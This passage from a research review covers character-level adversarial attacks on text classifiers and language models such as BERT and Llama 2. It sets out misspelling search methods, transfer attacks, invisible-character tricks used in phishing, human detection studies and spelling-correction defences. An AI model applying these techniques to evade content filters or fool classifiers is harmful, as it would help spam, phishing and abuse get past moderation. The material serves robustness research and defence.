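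Most of the remaining gap comes from two datasets. On DBPedia, where the task is to classify encyclopedia entries by topic, Replace-1 lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 70.8% and the CNN's by only 23.9%. On the Enron emails, the decreases were 59.5% for the LSTM and 20.1% for the CNN. Over the other six datasets, the average decrease was 62.3% for the LSTM and 57.4% for the CNN, and on AG's News the CNN's accuracy fell more than the LSTM's, by 65.8% compared with 60.1%.

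The gap on the Enron emails is hard to explain, since thirty edits can reach only about 16% of the words in an average email and the LSTM still receives the rest. The gap on DBPedia is easier to explain because thirty edits can hide more than half the words of an average entry from the LSTM, while the CNN still receives most of the letters. If an entry calls its subject a village and also names a district and a province, an attack on the CNN may run out of edits before it has damaged all these clues.

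The same edit budget can therefore damage the LSTM's input more than the CNN's. Thirty substitutions can remove thirty words from the LSTM's input but change only thirty characters of the CNN's, and some of those characters may be in the same word. If the CNN relies on "dreadful", several of that word's letters can rank highly. DeepWordBug doesn't update its ranking, so it may change four more letters of a word that the CNN stopped recognising after the first edit.

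The CNN's smaller drop in accuracy may thus reflect wasted edits as well as resistance to misspelling. Results for HotFlip, the gradient-based attack, support this. On AG's News, HotFlip needed only about ten changes in a text of 240 characters, while the CNN still had 30.8% accuracy after DeepWordBug's thirty. The comparison is rough because HotFlip had access to the model's parameters and attacked a different character-level model, but it shows that character input alone doesn't stop a small attack.

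### Why Temporal Head fails on the CNN

On average, Temporal Head lowered the CNN's accuracy about as much as random choice did (11.05% and 10.97%). It did better on six datasets, mostly by a small margin, but much worse on Amazon Full, where it lowered accuracy by 4.9%, compared with 16.5% for random choice.

The score was designed for recurrent networks and relies on the model's output for unfinished texts. An LSTM processes every text in order, at least in the forward direction, so it always handles the unfinished text along the way. A CNN processes the whole text at once, so it may not have seen unfinished texts in training.

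Single characters probably make the problem worse. In "the service was dreadful", the score for the f compares the CNN's predictions for "the service was dreadf" and "the service was dread". If the CNN already recognises the word at "dread", the letters after it get scores near zero, and one earlier letter may get the score for the whole word. The CNN's predictions may also swing widely when it has read only a few letters. Characters at the start of a text could then get high scores even if changing them has little effect on the prediction for the full text.

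This explanation is incomplete, because Temporal Tail also gives the CNN incomplete texts, yet it lowered accuracy by 31.8% on average. Reviews may often give their verdict near the end, which would favour a score that measures tokens together with the text after them, but the averages don't show whether this is the reason. Replace-1 keeps the rest of the text in place, which is probably why it was the strongest score against the CNN.

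### Vocabulary size and transfer between LSTMs

Vocabulary size made very little difference to the accuracy of word-level LSTMs under attack in an experiment by Gao and colleagues. To test whether a larger vocabulary would help, they trained four LSTMs with vocabularies of between 5,000 and 20,000 words and attacked each with the Combined score and substitutions.

The result makes sense, because a larger vocabulary protects a word only if it contains the misspelling. Adding rare but correctly spelt words doesn't help the model recognise "dreadfxl". It can even help the attacker slightly, because misspelling a word has no effect if the model didn't know the word to begin with. The words that decide a label tend to be common, though, and would be in even the smallest vocabulary. Including frequent misspellings might help against ordinary typing errors, but an attacker could easily get around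 this by inserting random letters.

Gao and colleagues also tested transfer, meaning whether texts altered to fool one model also fool another. They used four LSTMs, two that read text only forwards and two that read it in both directions. In each pair, one model learned its word vectors from scratch and the other started from GloVe, a published set of vectors learned from a large collection of text. With an edit-distance limit of 30, texts altered to fool one model lowered the accuracy of the others from around 90% to between 20% and 50%.

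An attacker could therefore train an LSTM, use it to prepare the misspellings and send only the finished texts to the target. The attacker would not need the target's class scores, which most black-box attacks in this literature require, but would need suitable training data and a target model similar to the LSTM.

The test covered only LSTMs, which makes it an easy test of transfer between model families. A misspelling that becomes the unknown token in one word-level model will usually do so in another, so only the choice of words has to carry over, and models trained for the same task are likely to rely on many of the same words. A character CNN or BERT might also rely on "dreadful" but still recognise it when it is misspelled as "dreadfxl". The misspellings would then fail even though the attack had chosen the right words.

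### What splitting does to a subword model

A misspelling removes or replaces letters, and it also makes a subword model's tokeniser split the word differently. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, isolate the second effect by changing the split while keeping the text identical byte for byte. For example, a model whose vocabulary contains "prob" and "able" can receive "probable" as those two pieces, although its tokeniser would normally produce a single token.

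Jain and colleagues gave OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, programming prompts split into tokens in unusual ways, and measured how far these splits shifted the model's internal representation of the prompt. They repeated this at successive stages of training. The average shift shrank in all the layers they followed except the last, where it grew. Typing errors produced the same pattern. The model had thus partly learned to treat different spellings and splits of a prompt alike, although it was trained only on the standard splits.

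An unusual split also affected the model's answers but didn't reliably make them wrong. On programming and mathematics problems, the model usually still addressed the right task, and on some problems it was more likely to find a correct solution. Splitting alone therefore does limited harm to a model of this kind. A split such as "dread" + "ful" still spells the original word, but an attack that produces "dread" + "fx" + "l" also removes one of its letters. The experiment doesn't show how much of a classifier's lost accuracy under attack comes from the split and how much from the missing letters.

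Khan and P (2026), in *Antares-Smaug*, altered the characters of texts in 16 ways and measured how many correct answers three versions of a classifier lost. All three tended to lose more correct answers when an edit added more tokens, with rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.96, where 1 would mean the same order. The three versions are built on the same transformer, and the texts and labels are synthetic. Edits that add many tokens also tend to alter much of the text, so the correlation doesn't prove that splitting text into more tokens causes the loss.

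An attacker can no longer treat misspellings of the same word as interchangeable, as they could against a word-level model, because some leave a recognisable piece and others don't. Testing more misspellings should therefore help an attack much more against BERT or a language model than against the LSTM.

### BERT and Llama 2 under a weak and a strong search

Llama 2-Chat 7B, a language model that Meta released in 2023, looks much more robust than BERT when DeepWordBug is the attack. In tests by Abad Rocamora and colleagues on the short film reviews in SST-2, DeepWordBug succeeded on 81.39% of texts against BERT and 50.82% against Llama 2. The gap was much smaller with Charmer-Fast, the version of their own attack that keeps one position per step, which succeeded on 100% of texts against BERT and 95.47% against Llama 2.

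The table gives success rates and mean edit distances for SST-2 and two sentence-pair tasks, QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question) and RTE (whether one sentence implies another).

| Dataset | Attack | BERT success | BERT distance | Llama 2 success | Llama 2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | DeepWordBug | 81.39% | 3.74 | 50.82% | 5.24 |
| SST-2 | Charmer-Fast | 100% | 1.74 | 95.47% | 2.55 |
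| QNLI | DeepWordBug | 71.57% | 4.52 | 49.93% | 3.86 |
| QNLI | Charmer-Fast | 94.69% | 2.21 | 93.51% | 2.40 |
| RTE | DeepWordBug | 65.67% | 1.64 | 50.97% | 2.67 |
| RTE | Charmer-Fast | 89.55% | 1.36 | 97.10% | 1.68 |

Llama 2 is more robust than BERT to DeepWordBug, by 31 percentage points on SST-2, 22 on QNLI and 15 on RTE. Its advantage shrinks under Charmer-Fast to 5 points on SST-2 and 1 on QNLI, and on RTE it is more vulnerable than BERT by more than 7 points.

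On SST-2, DeepWordBug failed on 49.18% of the reviews that Llama 2 had classified correctly, and Charmer-Fast failed on 4.53%. Even if both attacks failed on all of that 4.53%, Charmer-Fast found adversarial examples that DeepWordBug missed for at least 44.65% of the reviews, or more than nine in ten of DeepWordBug's failures. Most of Llama 2's apparent robustness to DeepWordBug therefore comes from the attack's limitations.

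Those limitations include DeepWordBug's search and its stricter rules, which excluded some of the adversarial examples it missed. Similar rules made little difference to Charmer's success against BERT on SST-2, which suggests that the search matters more, but this may not hold for Llama 2.

Llama 2 may still be somewhat harder to fool than BERT. When nearly every attack succeeds, edit distance is a better measure of this than success rate. On SST-2, Charmer-Fast needed an average of 2.55 edits against Llama 2, about 47% more than the 1.74 it needed against BERT. Part of this difference may come from a shortcut in the attack. Because running a large model is slow, Abad Rocamora and colleagues first masked each token to find the important ones, then searched for positions only within those. Such a search can miss the best position and therefore need more edits.

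The two classifiers differ in size, training data and how they were adapted to the task. The BERT model was fine-tuned on the task, while Llama 2 received its instructions in a prompt. The comparison can't show which of these differences accounts for the extra edits.

TextBugger's results show that a single older attack is unreliable for comparing models. Used alone, it would make Llama 2 look more robust than BERT on SST-2, where the attack's success rate was 41.89% against Llama 2 and 68.49% against BERT, but less robust on RTE, where the rates were 79.61% and 74.13%.

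### Random typing errors in newer models

Recent work on how language models handle misspellings has mostly studied typing errors that no attacker chose. These studies measure how much accuracy a model loses in ordinary use, not how much an attacker could make it lose.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, tested 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families in 12 languages. Their program imitates human typing. It replaces letters with their neighbours on each language's keyboard, swaps letters typed with different hands, and picks long words more often than short ones, but doesn't alter numbers. Zhao and colleagues set the number of errors to 10%, 40% or 70% of the number of words, and put errors only in the test questions, not in the instructions.

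Errors hurt classification less than other tasks. When the models decided whether one sentence implies another, errors at the 10% rate barely affected the Qwen models, and even at 70% the OLMo models lost less than 10 percentage points. On school mathematics problems, which require several steps of reasoning, the Qwen models' accuracy dropped from about 40% to about 27% at the 70% rate.

The effect of model size depends on how one measures the loss. The table shows the relative decrease in score at the 10% error rate, averaged over tasks and languages, for models trained to follow instructions. The figures in brackets give the same losses in points, calculated from the published scores.

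| Family | Smallest model | Middle model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma (1, 4 and 12 billion parameters) | 9.9% (2.4) | 5.7% (2.9) | 3.7% (2.3) |
| OLMo (1, 7 and 13 billion) | 9.5% (1.7) | 7.9% (2.5) | 4.3% (1.7) |
| Qwen (1.7, 4 and 8 billion) | 5.7% (1.7) | 8.2% (4.0) | 5.7% (2.9) |

Zhao and colleagues conclude from the relative drops in accuracy that larger models are somewhat more robust. In accuracy points, however, the largest Gemma and OLMo models lost about as much as the smallest, and the largest Qwen model lost more. The relative drop shrinks mainly because larger models start from higher scores. But comparing points favours small models, because a model that is close to guessing on a multiple-choice test has little accuracy to lose. Neither measure gives clear evidence that larger models are more robust.

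Training a model to follow instructions raised its scores on clean text but didn't make it more robust either. The instruction-trained Gemma models fell from about 48% to 33% on the mathematics problems at the 40% error rate. Typing errors also lowered scores by almost the same amount when the prompt included up to five solved examples.

Language made a larger difference. With errors at the 10% rate, the Gemma models' average score in English rose by 2.0% of its original value, while the Qwen models' score fell by 5.6% and the OLMo models' by 3.0%. In Russian, the Gemma models' score fell by 11.9%, and in Bengali, the Qwen models' score fell by 17.5%. Zhao and colleagues attribute such differences to the amount of training data and familiarity with the Latin script. Results on English reviews may therefore understate the problem for classifiers in other languages.

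In Korean, a count of visible characters can be a poor measure of a typing error. Each Korean character is a syllable built from two or more letters, which the user types one at a time. Typing the letters of one syllable in the wrong order can break it into three separate characters, so a single slip can produce a Levenshtein distance of 3. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, introduced such errors into 35,030 four-choice exam questions, altering between 5% and 25% of the syllables.

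All four main models lost accuracy as the errors increased. The largest loss was 10.0 percentage points, for EXAONE 7.8B, a model trained on Korean and English. When letters were out of order, the 2.4B version lost an average of 3.5 points across the five error rates, compared with 5.8 for the 7.8B version. The smaller model started closer to the 25% accuracy expected from guessing, but it also lost a smaller share of its lead over guessing (21% compared with 26%).

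Deleting spaces had almost no effect on these models. Lee and Lee suggest that the tokenisers partly recover word boundaries when they split the text. Deleting a space and changing a letter both count as an edit distance of 1, but the tokeniser can largely correct for the deleted space and not for the changed letter.

People typing Japanese usually enter the sound of a word in Latin letters, which software converts into Japanese characters, so a small slip can produce a very different text. If someone types "sanak" instead of "sanka", the word for participation, the software may produce two unrelated characters followed by a "k". In *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026) tested eleven models with 0.5 to 20 billion parameters on such errors, altering 10% of the eligible characters or words.

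Swapped and replaced keystrokes lowered accuracy on all three question sets. Three other kinds of error had little effect. One of these, replacing Latin letters and digits with wide versions, can change the tokens but not the meaning. This fits the evidence from OLMo-2 that a model can cope with unfamiliar tokens if the information is still there. But only 128 questions were sampled from each set, so an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of almost 9 percentage points, and a modest effect could easily go unnoticed.

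### Chosen edits and random ones

A model can handle random errors well and still be easy to attack. An average SST-2 review has about 106 characters, or roughly 20 words, so a 10% error rate would put about two typing errors in it. At that rate, the three model families tested by Zhao and colleagues lost at most 5.6% of their average score in English. Charmer-Fast changed Llama 2's label for 95% of the SST-2 reviews that the model had classified correctly, with an average of 2.55 edits. Differences in models and tasks are unlikely to explain why similar numbers of edits had such different effects.

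The 2018 experiments show the same contrast within one model. Thirty substitutions at random positions lowered the character CNN's accuracy by 11% on average, while thirty at positions chosen by Replace-1 lowered it by 49%. DeepWordBug picked the new letters at random in both cases, so the difference comes from the choice of positions.

The choice of replacement matters too. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared random replacement tokens with harmful ones found using the model's gradient, placing both at the same random positions in encyclopedia texts. In GPT-2, the gradient-chosen tokens did more damage to the model's predictions of the text and to its internal representations. The effect on the models' output was consistent across four sizes of GPT-2 and two Qwen2.5 models.

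Chan and colleagues replaced whole tokens and didn't test deliberately chosen misspellings, so their result supports the general point but doesn't show how strong a character-level attack would be. They also tested random typing errors, and the effect of a given error rate depended heavily on whether it counted characters or tokens. Replacing 5% of the characters with neighbouring keys raised GPT-2's average loss from 3.92 to 5.91, while replacing 5% of the tokens with random ones raised it only to 4.81. Changing 5% of the characters alters about 23% of five-letter words, so the typing errors affected far more of the text. Part of the increase from typing errors is unavoidable, because the loss measures how well the model predicts the text, and misspelt words are hard to predict even for a model that interprets them correctly.

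Realistic typing errors may be milder than random ones because similar errors appear in models' training data. Zhao and colleagues compared their keyboard-based errors with those from a simpler program that ignores the keyboard, testing both on a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. At the 40% rate, the model's accuracy on mathematics problems was 42.7% with the realistic errors and 26.0% with the simpler ones. The difference was under 2 points on reading comprehension and under 1 point on judging whether one sentence implies another. If the simpler program also altered numbers, that might explain the large gap in mathematics instead.

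If familiarity protects a model, it protects mainly against common misspellings, and an attacker can look for unusual ones. Charmer tests every character in its alphabet at a promising position, so it can find a misspelling that the model hasn't learned to interpret. DeepWordBug's four random candidates for a word may all be harmless. This could explain why DeepWordBug's success rate dropped so much from BERT to Llama 2 while Charmer's hardly changed.

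### What to expect from byte-level models

Byte-level models are sometimes proposed as a way to avoid the problems of tokenisation. Jain and colleagues mention several but test only models that use tokens. GPT-2 and Qwen are subword models, even though their tokenisers are also called "byte-level". These tokenisers build pieces of words from bytes, so they can represent any string without an unknown token, but the model's input is still these pieces, and a misspelling still changes how a word is split.

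None of the attacks or typing-error tests described above included a true byte-level model, so we can only infer its robustness from how it processes text. Substituting one English letter would change one byte among hundreds and leave the others the same. A random typing error should therefore do less damage than it does to a model that treats the misspelled word as unknown or splits it into unfamiliar pieces. The advantage would be smaller for scripts whose characters take several bytes. A Korean syllable takes three bytes, and breaking it into three separate letters would replace them with nine.

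Edits chosen by an attacker can still fool a model that receives each letter separately, as the character CNN does. Replace-1 lowered its accuracy by 49% on average. A byte-level transformer is much newer and might make better use of the surrounding text, but nothing in its input prevents an attacker from finding the few letters that matter most.

A useful test would be to train a byte-level and a subword model on the same labelled texts, then attack both with Charmer using the same alphabet. The attack's success rate would need to be reported for each budget from one edit upwards, because with ten edits it could be close to 100% on both models, hiding any difference. DeepWordBug alone wouldn't be enough, since a byte-level model could resist its random misspellings and still fail after one well-chosen edit.

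## Does a small edit distance mean that readers notice nothing?

A small edit distance doesn't guarantee that readers will miss the change or understand the text the same way. Changing one letter can reverse a sentence's meaning without leaving a visible error. Inserting thirty invisible characters produces a much larger edit distance but can leave the text looking exactly the same.

Edit distance is still a reasonable first approximation. People can easily read text with a few typing errors, so a limit on the number of edits should usually keep a text readable. It also needs no model or human judges, and always gives the same number for the same two texts.

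### Meaning, label and suspicion

An altered text can fail with readers because its meaning has changed, because they would label it differently, or because it looks tampered with. The examples below are invented, and the answers are judgements, not measurements.

| Original | Altered text | Distance | Same meaning? | Same label from a person? | Looks altered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the service was dreadful | the service was dreadfxl | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
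| the food is not good | the food is now good | 1 | No | No | No |
| profits fell by 3% | profits fell by 8% | 1 | No | Yes (business news) | No |
| the film is garbage | the film is garage | 1 | If the reader guesses the word | Probably | Yes |
| never dull and often very funny | often dull and never very funny | 8 | No | No | No |

A classifier is right to change its label to positive for "the food is now good", although the change would count as a successful attack.

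In the last row, eight substitutions exchange "never" and "often". The review has only 31 characters, so a budget of 30 is almost enough to replace all of them. Tying the budget to length helps prevent large changes to short texts, but a single edit can still change the meaning. A limit of 10% of the characters, as in the HotFlip experiments, would allow three edits here and rule out the exchange. It would also allow two edits in "the food is not good", where the attacker needs only one.

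How much readers' suspicion matters depends on the attacker's aim. In *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) contrast offensive comments with fake reviews and phishing emails. An offensive comment that gets past a filter can look odd as long as people understand the insult, but a fake review or phishing email must also seem genuine.

### Do people still give the same label?

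In the 2018 tests of TextBugger, 297 crowd workers labelled 500 unaltered texts and 500 altered ones that had fooled a classifier. They judged whether film reviews were positive or negative and whether online comments were toxic. They gave the original label to 95.5% of the unaltered texts and 94.9% of the altered ones. They also marked suspicious words, and found 30% of the errors that TextBugger had added and 38% of the errors that were already there.

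The TextBugger result is good evidence that people still label a text correctly after a light attack. But DeepWordBug's edit-distance limit of 30 is enough to misspell more than half the words in a typical Yahoo question, and the TextBugger result doesn't show that people would still label such a text correctly.

Studies of word replacement give mixed results. In *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020), five workers labelled each of 100 altered texts per dataset. On IMDB film reviews, their majority label was right only 2% less often than on the originals. A larger survey, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), covered nine word-replacement attacks on three datasets. According to a summary by Tonni and colleagues, people were likely to mislabel more than 25% of the examples from five of the nine attacks. Misspellings may mislead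 readers less than synonyms do, because a reader can often work out the intended word, but neither study tested misspellings.

### Do readers spot the errors?

In *Adv-BERT*, Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020) gave ten people three seconds per sentence to look for typing errors in 100 film-review examples. The errors were in the words that matter most to BERT (those with the largest gradients), in the least important words, or in random words. The table shows the average number of sentences in which readers spotted an error, presumably out of 100, with BERT's accuracy in brackets. Without errors, its accuracy was 92.9%.

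| Most errors allowed | Important words | Unimportant words | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9 (69.0%) | 19.8 (91.7%) | 20.0 (86.1%) |
| 3 | 25.1 (57.5%) | 33.4 (89.0%) | 39.9 (74.8%) |
| 5 | 18.8 (53.6%) | 41.3 (87.2%) | 45.6 (60.8%) |

A single error in an important word lowered BERT's accuracy by 24 percentage points, while one in an unimportant word lowered it by about 1. Readers noticed errors in unimportant words slightly more often. Sun and colleagues suggest that these are often very common words, such as "it" and "the", which are so familiar that an error stands out. Their example is "ut's a charming and often affecting journey", which looks strange to a person but doesn't change BERT's label.

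The gap between 18.8 and 41.3 in the last row is less convincing. The algorithm stops adding errors once BERT's label changes, which happens much sooner when it targets important words. The sentences attacked this way therefore probably contained fewer errors, which would also explain why readers spotted errors in fewer sentences with a limit of five than with a limit of three. The comparison at one error avoids this problem, but the difference there is only about four sentences.

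Sun and colleagues set a three-second limit because the task would be easy with more time. Their figures therefore apply better to someone skimming reviews than to a moderator examining a suspicious message.

### How suspicious does a misspelling look?

A reader can notice an error without suspecting an attack, since people make typing errors too. Tonni and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate 603 unaltered and 603 altered film-review sentences from 1 (very confident that a human wrote the sentence, with no computer alteration) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it).

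| Text | Mean rating | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 2.05 | 17% |
| GeneticAttack (synonyms) | 2.23 | 21% |
| TextFooler (synonyms) | 2.24 | 21% |
| Attack by Pruthi and others (misspellings) | 2.55 | 30% |
| BAE (words that BERT predicts from the context) | 2.68 | 35% |

Workers rated the misspelt sentences significantly more suspicious than the originals, but still gave 60% of them a rating of 1 or 2. One misspelt review began "gaced with the kind of social texture", which could easily be a human typing error. On average, workers found sentences from TextFooler, which substitutes synonyms, less suspicious than the misspelt ones. But synonyms can look much stranger than a typing error. In the same review, TextFooler changed "american teen comedies" to "usa childish comedies".

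Readers are also more suspicious when they expect alterations. In a smaller survey, Tonni and colleagues told workers that most of the sentences were altered. The mean suspicion rating rose to 2.42 for unaltered sentences and 2.70 for misspelt ones, and the gap between the two narrowed.

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* proposed showing judges a shuffled mix of real and altered texts, and calling an altered text non-suspicious if no more than a set percentage of judges identify it as altered. With ten judges per text, people correctly identified texts altered by TextFooler 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Unaltered text can also look suspicious. Five of the ten judges thought a computer had altered a genuine review that called a film "a formula family tearjerker told with a heavy irish brogue".

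In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, readers judged 60.3% of the altered texts and 21.4% of the originals to be computer-altered. When Tonni and colleagues count every rating above 1 as suspicious, 71% of their altered texts are suspicious, but so are 61% of their unaltered sentences. The two studies therefore don't really agree, even though their figures for altered texts are similar. The share of texts that readers consider altered depends heavily on how researchers ask the question.

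Tonni and colleagues also compared the suspicion ratings with standard measures of similarity between the altered and original texts. The correlations were close to zero: −0.06 for BLEU, which counts shared sequences of words, and −0.14 for BLEURT, the strongest. They didn't test Levenshtein distance, so this is only indirect evidence against it as a predictor of suspicion.

Disagreement between readers could explain part of the weak correlation. Three workers rated each of 315 sentences, and all three agreed on only 43. But the ratings contained some signal, because a model trained to predict them from the text and other features reached a correlation of 0.52. When Tonni and colleagues used this model to restrict TextFooler, a majority of five workers found the restricted attack's text more human-like in 18 of 23 pairs. Limiting suspicion directly therefore seems possible, at least for attacks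 that substitute synonyms.

### Comparing sentence embeddings

Some attacks limit the change in meaning by comparing sentence embeddings. An encoder, such as Google's Universal Sentence Encoder, turns each text into a list of several hundred numbers, with similar texts meant to get similar lists. For two lists p and q, the usual measure is cosine similarity:

similarity = (p · q) / (‖p‖ × ‖q‖)

Cosine similarity divides the sum of the products of two lists' matching entries by the product of the lists' lengths as vectors. For example, p = (3, 4) and q = (4, 3) give (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, while identical lists give 1. TextBugger requires this similarity to be above 0.8.

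In principle, embedding similarity can distinguish "not" from "now" and accept a harmless misspelling. But the encoder that produces the embeddings is a language model and can fail on the same misspellings as the classifier. Le, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbations in the Wild*, argue that embedding similarity works for attacks that replace words or sentences but not for attacks on characters. Encoders are trained mostly on correctly spelt text, so a spelling such as "mor0ns" is unlike their training data, although any reader understands it.

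A minimum embedding similarity can reject edits that people would read without trouble. It could also accept edits that change the meaning, because one altered word in a 200-word review may barely move the embedding of the whole text. A high similarity score is weak evidence that a misspelt text kept its meaning unless people have checked the scores on similar misspellings.

### Misspellings that people already use

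Le and colleagues point out that attacks usually follow rules that researchers invented, such as swapping two letters. Their attack, ANTHRO, instead uses altered spellings that people have written. They collected more than 600,000 of these spellings from over 18 million texts, many of them offensive comments whose writers had reason to disguise words.

ANTHRO finds these spellings by sound as well as edit distance. It builds on Soundex, a method for indexing surnames that keeps the first letter, drops the vowels and turns the remaining consonants into digits, so that "Smith" and "Smyth" both become S530. Le and colleagues extended it to recognise lookalikes such as "0" for "o", and to keep more of the opening letters so that fewer unrelated words share a code. To attack a word, ANTHRO looks up spellings that share its code and lie within a small Levenshtein distance, which was 1 in the main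 tests, and picks the one that most lowers the classifier's score for the correct label. For example, "republikan" is a candidate for replacing "republican" because it sounds the same and differs by one letter.

Le and colleagues tested how realistic the attacks were by generating altered spellings of offensive words and searching for them in Reddit and news comments. The Reddit test covered five words and counted a spelling if at least 50 people had used it. The news test covered more than 3,000 words and 34 million comments.

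| Attack | Spellings found on Reddit | Spellings found in news comments |
|---|---|---|
| ANTHRO | 82.4% | 55.7% |
| TextBugger | 51.6% | 7.1% |
| DeepWordBug (lookalike characters) | 0% | 0.27% |

ANTHRO had an advantage because it took some of its spellings from Reddit and news comments. The DeepWordBug row covers only OpenAttack's default lookalike characters, not the original attack's swaps and deletions.

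Le and colleagues showed people a toxic comment with two altered versions that had fooled BERT, one from ANTHRO and one from TextBugger, and asked which better kept the meaning and which a human was more likely to have written. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference and higher scores favour ANTHRO, crowd workers gave 0.82 for meaning and 0.71 for human authorship, and professional annotators gave 0.75 and 0.70. The reported improvements of "over 50%" in meaning and 40% in human-likeness are relative to 0.5, so they don't mean that ANTHRO preserved the meaning of 50% more texts.

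The reasons people gave included factors that edit distance doesn't measure. They found "ign0rant" more natural than "ignorajt", although both are one substitution from "ignorant". They also objected to edits that formed another word, such as "dub" for "dumb". ANTHRO's edits were more realistic but fooled an undefended BERT less often than TextBugger's on all three datasets. *CRYPTEXT* (2023) offers a searchable database of such human-written spellings. Realism also depends on where the text appears, since a disguised insult that looks natural on Reddit might look suspicious in a business email.

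### Edits that no reader sees

Edit distance can also overstate how visible a change is. If an attacker puts a zero-width space between every two letters of "dreadful", the distance is 7, but the word looks the same on most screens. Replacing every "o" in a text with its Cyrillic lookalike adds one edit per letter and is almost as hard to see. A limit of 5 edits would rule out the seven invisible spaces but allow "not" to become "now".

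Spammers have used invisible characters for years. Microsoft's *Trend spotting email techniques* (2021) describes phishing campaigns that used them to break up keywords in the subject line or body. Microsoft (2026) reports a much larger campaign promoting business loans that put an invisible character inside words such as "funding". Readers still saw the word, but a filter searching for that exact string would miss it, and a model that reads pieces of words might receive unfamiliar tokens.

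Microsoft's systems detected the invisible characters in more than 1.3 million messages on 9 February 2026, the day the surge began. The volume later peaked at 2.37 million a day, and heavy use lasted about three months. This doesn't show that the trick worked, because Microsoft says that other checks, such as sender and link reputation, flagged over 99% of the messages without relying on the characters. The characters are also rare enough in ordinary email to be a strong warning sign, so an edit that the recipient can't see may be very easy for a program to detect.

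## Can spelling correction or training on altered text stop the attacks?

Spelling correction and training on altered text can both help, but neither has stopped an attacker who searches for edits that get past it. Spelling correctors restore much of a classifier's accuracy when the attacker chose the misspellings without taking the corrector into account. When attackers could use any character and test their edits on the classifier with the corrector in place, they succeeded on every text. Training on altered text did better in a test against a strong attack, but that test allowed only one edit per text.

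### Correcting DeepWordBug's misspellings

In 2018, Gao and colleagues tried the simplest defence, spelling correction. They ran the Python package autocorrect on news items altered by DeepWordBug, then gave the corrected text to a word-level LSTM. The LSTM's accuracy on unaltered items was 88.45%.

| Edit in each chosen word | Accuracy under attack | After correction | Share of the loss recovered |
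|---|---|---|---|
| Insert one letter | 12.28% | 82.07% | 92% |
| Swap two neighbours | 14.77% | 77.34% | 85% |
| Substitute one letter | 12.28% | 74.85% | 82% |
| Delete one letter | 14.06% | 62.43% | 65% |
| Substitute two letters | 11.90% | 54.54% | 56% |
| Delete two letters | 14.25% | 33.67% | 26% |

Insertions are probably the easiest to repair because all the original letters are still there. A deletion loses information. "Tem" is one edit from "Team", but also from "Term", "Them" and "Temp", and a corrector that processes one word at a time has no context for choosing between them. When two letters were deleted from each chosen word, accuracy after correction wasn't far above the 25% expected from guessing among four topics.

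These figures overstate how well the corrector works, because DeepWordBug chose its edits by querying the LSTM alone. Abad Rocamora and colleagues found with Charmer that texts altered to fool one model are much less likely to fool another, so adversarial examples made against the original model are a weak test of a changed system. An adaptive attack searches against the whole defended system. Here it would query the corrector and the LSTM together and discard any misspelling that the corrector repairs.

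Gao and colleagues also object that the corrector was slow because it couldn't process texts in batches. They add that deliberate misspellings are a sign of spam, which a classifier can't use if it receives only the corrected text.

Another simple defence is to reject any text that the classifier labels with low confidence. On the Enron emails, a threshold of 0.9 would have stopped only about one in ten of DeepWordBug's successful examples.

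### Predicting the intended word

*Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) replaced the off-the-shelf corrector with a neural network that uses the whole sentence. The network learns from ordinary text that a program has misspelt, so it needs no labels, and one network can serve several classifiers.

The network represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters in between. "Beautiful" and "beuatiful" therefore have the same representation. An LSTM reads these representations in both directions and predicts the correct word at each position. In an example from *adversarial misspellings*, the code repository by Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, the corrector turns "nicset atcing I have ever witsesed" into "nicest acting i have ever witnessed". To correct the last word, it had to add a missing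 n as well as reorder the letters.

The main network can output only 10,000 words and returns the unknown token for anything else. The corrector can then leave the word as it was, replace it with a neutral word such as "a", or pass it to a second network with a vocabulary of about 78,000 words. Pruthi and colleagues tested all three options on film reviews in which a program had misspelt every word of four or more letters, apart from stop words. The corrector got 10.2% of words wrong when it left unrecognised words alone, 10.6% with the neutral word and 6.9% with the second network. After the Deadline, an open-source spelling corrector, got 11.2% wrong.

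The defence also worked well against edits chosen to fool the classifier. One such edit per review lowered the accuracy of a BERT classifier from 90.3% to 45.8%, and the corrector raised it to 75%. The next table compares the corrector with adversarial training (training the classifier on altered texts) against three kinds of edit.

| One edit per review | Adversarial training | Word recognition |
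|---|---|---|
| Swap | 69.2% | 88.3% |
| Deletion | 63.6% | 81.1% |
| Insertion | 50.0% | 78.0% |

As expected, swaps did almost no damage, because the attack could swap only inner letters, which leaves the network's input unchanged.

The corrector with the fewest errors didn't always give the most robust classifier. Pruthi and colleagues explain this with a quantity they call sensitivity. If an attacker can make n altered versions of a sentence, and the corrector turns them into u different inputs for the classifier, then

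sensitivity = the average of u / n over all sentences.

Suppose an attacker has ten misspellings of a word. Corrector A repairs seven and passes the other three on unchanged, which gives four different outputs and a sensitivity of 0.4. Corrector B repairs five and replaces the rest with "a", which gives two outputs and a sensitivity of 0.2. B makes more mistakes, but it leaves the attacker one wrong output to try on the classifier instead of three.

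The same reasoning explains why Pruthi and colleagues found character and word-piece models more vulnerable than word-level ones, which seems to contradict DeepWordBug's result. Their attack tried every permitted edit, so, unlike DeepWordBug's random edits, it could exploit the many different inputs that misspellings produce for a character model.

### Giving similar spellings one code

In *Robust Encodings*, Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) tested the word-recognition defence against a heavier attack that could put one typing error in every word. Under this attack, accuracy averaged 35.3% over six classification tasks. Their own defence gives the same code to words that are easy to confuse, without trying to recover the intended word. The classifier trains and runs on these codes.

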